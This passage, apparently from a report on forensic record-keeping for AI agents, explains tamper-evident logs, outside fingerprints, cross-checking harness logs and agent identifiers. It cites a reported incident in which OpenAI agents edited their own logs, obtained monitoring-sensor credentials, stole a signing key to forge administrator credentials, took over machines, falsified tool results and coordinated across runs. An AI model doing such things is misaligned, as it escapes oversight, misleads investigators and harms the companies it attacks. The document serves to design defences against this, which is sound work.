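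Storing the transcripts from an investigation of this size costs little. If each is two million tokens long, 1,300 transcripts come to roughly 10 gigabytes of text, which fits on a phone. Protecting that text is harder, because it can contain stolen passwords, customers' data and trade secrets.

Where a company keeps its records matters as much as how long it keeps them. Agents at OpenAI could edit the logs inside their own containers, but the transcripts survived because a different mechanism had recorded them. On 19 July, agents obtained credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that they used these credentials, but an agent that controls the sensors might be able to stop the logging. The system that stores the records should therefore have its own logins and let other systems add entries but not delete them.

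A long list of records can still omit the one needed to check a claim. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends working backwards from the claim. Before anyone checks it, the company should specify the exact rule, the actions and dates the rule covers, the records that would show whether it was followed, and who writes each record. For example, checking the claim that "a person approves every external email" requires the agent's log, a separate log of approvals and the mail server's log of sent emails. Records can also leave out necessary details. The minimum fields in a draft internet standard for agent identity include the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient.

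### How a log can expose later changes

Tamper-evident logs rely on a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long. Changing one letter of the data produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same fingerprint.

In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint includes the one before:

h(i) = H(h(i − 1), entry i)

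Here H is the hash function and h(i) is the fingerprint after entry i. Suppose a log has 1,000 entries and somebody changes entry 400. Anyone who recomputes the chain will find that h(400) and every later fingerprint no longer match the recorded ones, because each fingerprint depends on the one before it.

To confirm that a chain contains a particular entry, a checker may have to work through thousands of others. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software fingerprints every entry, then pairs the fingerprints and fingerprints each pair, repeating this until only one fingerprint, the root, is left. To prove that an entry belongs to the tree, the company supplies the entry and the neighbouring fingerprint at each level. The checker combines them step by step and sees whether the result equals the root.

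The agents' message board had about 1.2 million marked entries. Twenty rounds of pairing cover only about 1.05 million, so the tree needs 21. The proof for any one entry is therefore 21 fingerprints, or 672 bytes, and the checker does not have to read the other entries.

This technology is widely used, though not for AI agents. *Right to History* (2026) cites Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that covers billions of the certificates websites use to prove their identity.

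*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) gives the best measurements of the time and storage needed to keep checkable records of agent activity. Its prototype, tested mainly on simulated activity, took about 48 microseconds per event and stored 512 bytes, compared with 272 for a plain log. At that rate, 1.2 million events would need about a minute of computing time and 600 megabytes. Real tool results are often much longer than the simulated ones, so the storage would be larger, but the fingerprints would add little to it.

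The prototype deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning, partly to protect privacy and trade secrets. Its records would be suitable for settling a dispute about what an agent did, but without the reasoning, the investigators at OpenAI would have lost most of their evidence about why the agent did it.

### Why an outsider must hold the latest fingerprint

A company that controls its log can change entry 400 and then recompute all 600 fingerprints after it. The new chain will look valid, and only somebody who already holds the old h(1,000) can detect the change.

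The same weakness lets a company keep two versions of a log and show them to different people. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by creating such double logs at ten positions. The hash chain and the Merkle tree exposed none of them, but comparing the logs with fingerprints stored elsewhere exposed all ten.

The outsider could be an auditor, a regulator, a timestamping service or a public log. A second department of the same company is a weaker choice. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that an append-only log the operator controls still requires others to trust the operator.

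Bindschaedler and colleagues used a public blockchain, which strangers can check without first agreeing on an intermediary. They estimated that recording one fingerprint for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a secondary network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. They measured the computing on a test network but assumed the fees. A lab that already works with an auditor probably doesn't need a blockchain, and they accept that a timestamping service may be simpler in that case.

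The more often a company sends fingerprints of its records to an outsider, the less anyone can rewrite unnoticed. If OpenAI had been sending an outsider a fingerprint of its package store every hour, investigators could have confirmed that the message board was intact up to the last hour before agents took over the store on 13 July. The process would have had to be automatic, since OpenAI's leaders did not know in early July that the board mattered.

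A fingerprint cannot restore deleted records, so the company also needs a protected copy. The outsider receives only the 32-byte fingerprints, which reveal no trade secrets.

### False entries and missing entries

A tamper-evident log shows that nobody changed the entries after they were written, but not that the entries were true or that they include everything that happened.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, made an agent's harness (the software around the model) falsify its own log in 28 runs. In half of the runs, the harness left out a reply from the model, and in the other half it added a sentence the model had never written. The harness's hash chain passed the check all 28 times.

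Logs can be incomplete even when nobody is being dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left some of the model's requests out of its logs in 19 of 28 ordinary runs, and the logs still looked complete. For instance, when the model asked for several tool calls at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

The remedy is a second log that the harness does not write. Dai and colleagues recorded what passed between the harness and the model, and separately what the harness did on the computer, then compared these records with the harness's own log. An entry found only in the outside log is an omission, and one found only in the harness's log may be an invention. The comparison exposed all 28 falsified logs. In a harder test, with the rules fixed beforehand, it found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for inventions raised no false alarms on 84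 unaltered logs. The outside log had to be about 1.08 times the size of the logs it checked, though the researchers' version took up 2.78 times as much space.

It is important to record both the model's traffic and what actually runs on the computer. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed test into a passed one before the model saw it, so the log of the model's traffic contained the same false result. The computer's own record of whether the test program had succeeded revealed the change in all 11 cases. OpenAI's agents falsified tool results in a similar way, by replacing the command that really ran. Some of them had also taken control of the virtual machine around their container, so a record of what ran would have been safe only outside that machine.

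In these tests, the computer's record showed whether a program had succeeded but not what it had printed. The tasks also lasted at most seven minutes, and the records of a multi-day attack by hundreds of agents would be much harder to reconcile.

Sequence numbers help with simpler losses. If a counter outside the container numbers each action before it runs, a log that jumps from 41 to 43 is missing an action. The counter can't number actions that bypass it. It should continue after a reset rather than start again, so that the gap stays visible. The system also needs to record the final number when a run ends, or nobody will notice if the last few actions are missing.

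Zhao proves a more general limit. Suppose an auditor has only the agent's own log, and every email in it was properly approved. The log would be identical if the agent had sent another email without approval and not logged it, so the auditor cannot confirm the claim that every email was approved, however carefully the company signed the log. A single unapproved email is enough to refute that claim if the log of approvals is complete.

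Finding a gap between records does not establish its cause. In Zhao's invented example, the mail server shows four emails and the agent's log shows three. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

A company that rents its model from a developer may have a second, independent record of each exchange, because some developers store their own copies. Dai and colleagues retrieved 708 of these copies and found that every one matched their outside log exactly. When a developer tests its own model, however, both copies belong to the same company.

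Few developers of agent software have adopted any of this. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that outsiders could check without trusting the software that wrote it. In September 2026, Zhao found that the international standard for AI logging was still in its final draft and a European one was awaiting approval.

### Identifiers that lead to the right company

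Good records are of little use to a victim who does not know which company has them. The hostname of OpenAI's package server helped Hugging Face and OpenAI connect their cases, but it worked as an identifier only by accident.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes giving each running agent an identifier made for that purpose. Existing substitutes have gaps. An access token for one service cannot link an agent's activity across services or connect the agent with the helpers it creates, and a network address may not single out one agent.

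A useful identifier for an AI agent would name the developer and include one code for the user and another for the run. The victim would read the name and send the codes to that developer, which could use them to find the transcript and stop the agent. For internal tests, the user code would identify the team responsible.

A permanent code would threaten privacy by letting websites track a person's agent. The developer can avoid most of this by issuing a new random code for each run and each website, and keeping the list that links codes to users. A victim could then get an attack stopped without learning the user's name, which the developer would release only through a legal process. The list would still be valuable to thieves and intrusive governments, so the developer should delete old entries on a fixed schedule.

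Forgery is harder to prevent, since somebody could copy an innocent company's identifier and attack under its name. The developer can add a digital signature that covers the time and destination, which makes a copied identifier useless elsewhere. But on 13 July, OpenAI's agents stole the package store's signing key and used it to create valid administrator credentials, so the developer would have to keep the key for identifiers in a system that no agent can reach.

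Criminals would leave the identifier out, and an agent that sends its traffic through someone else's machine could lose it, so a missing identifier doesn't rule out an AI agent. A valid identifier shows which agent made a request, but an attacker may have hijacked that agent. Identifiers would help most with accidents at companies that want to be identified. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged that such schemes were at an early stage and that it was too soon to tell whether they would work at scale.

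In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) suggest a way to trace an agent to the account running it without a permanent identifier. Somebody acting for the victim, such as a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive signal where the agent will read it. They then ask developers to search their logs from around that time for the account whose model received the signal. Each developer searches its own logs, so nobody else sees unrelated users' conversations.

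A random reference code works well if nobody is trying to hide. The researchers recovered every code that reached the model. An attacker could filter out such codes, so the researchers also tested combinations of ordinary features, such as a message's topic and tone, as markers. One version found 96.4% of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of the others. The success rate fell to 19.2% when the attacker knew the list of possible features and rewrote messages to remove them.

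Even a small error rate produces many false leads at a large company. If 10,000 other conversations were active at the time, an error rate of 1.5% would produce 150 false matches. A stricter version would produce about 20 but find only 79% of the marked conversations. A match therefore justifies looking at an account, but not suspending it automatically. Chocron and colleagues also want a review before anyone acts.

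The method does not cover models that attackers run on their own machines. It might have helped Hugging Face in July, but only if staff had planted a signal while the agents were still active and OpenAI had searched its internal test runs as well as its customers' accounts.

### Checking a record without handing it over

Labs have good reasons not to publish whole transcripts, but they can still let outsiders check a good deal. The simplest step is to publish the root fingerprint of each day's records. If a lab later releases an extract, anyone can confirm that it was in that day's records. This prevents the lab from inventing evidence after an incident, but the lab can still choose to release only the most flattering passages.

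An outside auditor should therefore choose which entries to open. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with its own key, so a company can reveal three entries out of a thousand and keep the rest secret. An auditor could pick 100 entries at random and ask for their keys. If the company had lost or was hiding 5% of the entries, the chance of the sample missing all of them would be 0.6% (0.95^100). But the scheme depends on the company's cooperation, and anyone who obtains the master key for a batch can read everything in it.

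Fingerprints can leak information. If an entry is short and predictable, such as a common command, an outsider can fingerprint likely guesses until one matches. Adding secret random data to each entry before taking its fingerprint prevents this.

Some questions require searching all the records. An investigator could write a query, such as a count of the runs that contacted a certain website, run it on the lab's premises, and take away only the total. If Wijk and colleagues had been able to run their own queries on records whose fingerprints an outsider already held, they would have known that nobody had changed or removed any of those records since the outsider received the fingerprints.

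Secure hardware could reduce the need to trust the lab's staff. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and produce a signed statement identifying the program. If every tool call had to pass through logging software run this way, an outsider could check that the lab was using the published version and had not switched it off. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this to future work and warn that attackers might steal the hardware's keys or bypass the protected area.

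### OpenAI's announced changes

OpenAI's August report includes a plan for better monitoring and incident response. The plan covers some of the records listed above but focuses on detecting problems quickly.

| Need | What OpenAI announced | What the plan leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing network traffic to a run | Common monitoring of logins, networks and system changes, with fewer routes out | Whether each connection will be linked to one run |
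| Knowing what a machine really ran | More sensors on the machines that host agents | Whether an agent that takes over a machine could alter their records |
| Understanding motive | Monitoring of written reasoning, eventually wherever a model has tools | How long OpenAI will keep the reasoning |
| Reviewing staff decisions | Severity levels, named teams and clear authority to stop a test | Whether staff must write down their reasons |
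| Exact times and activity lost in resets | Nothing specific | Whether future transcripts will have the same gaps |
| Proof that nobody altered the records | Nothing specific | Whether any outsider will hold fingerprints or copies |

The response rules are a clear improvement. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors find something worrying, and the most severe alerts will reach them at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds.

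For a case like the 27 June alert, the planned severity levels matter more than the time limit because they cover unauthorised coordination between separate runs, which is what the responders had found.

If the new system fails, investigators could still face transcripts without timestamps and logs that only OpenAI can vouch for. Adding timestamps is routine engineering. OpenAI could also send a 32-byte fingerprint of the logs every hour to one of the outside assessors it already works with, who wouldn't need to read any transcripts.
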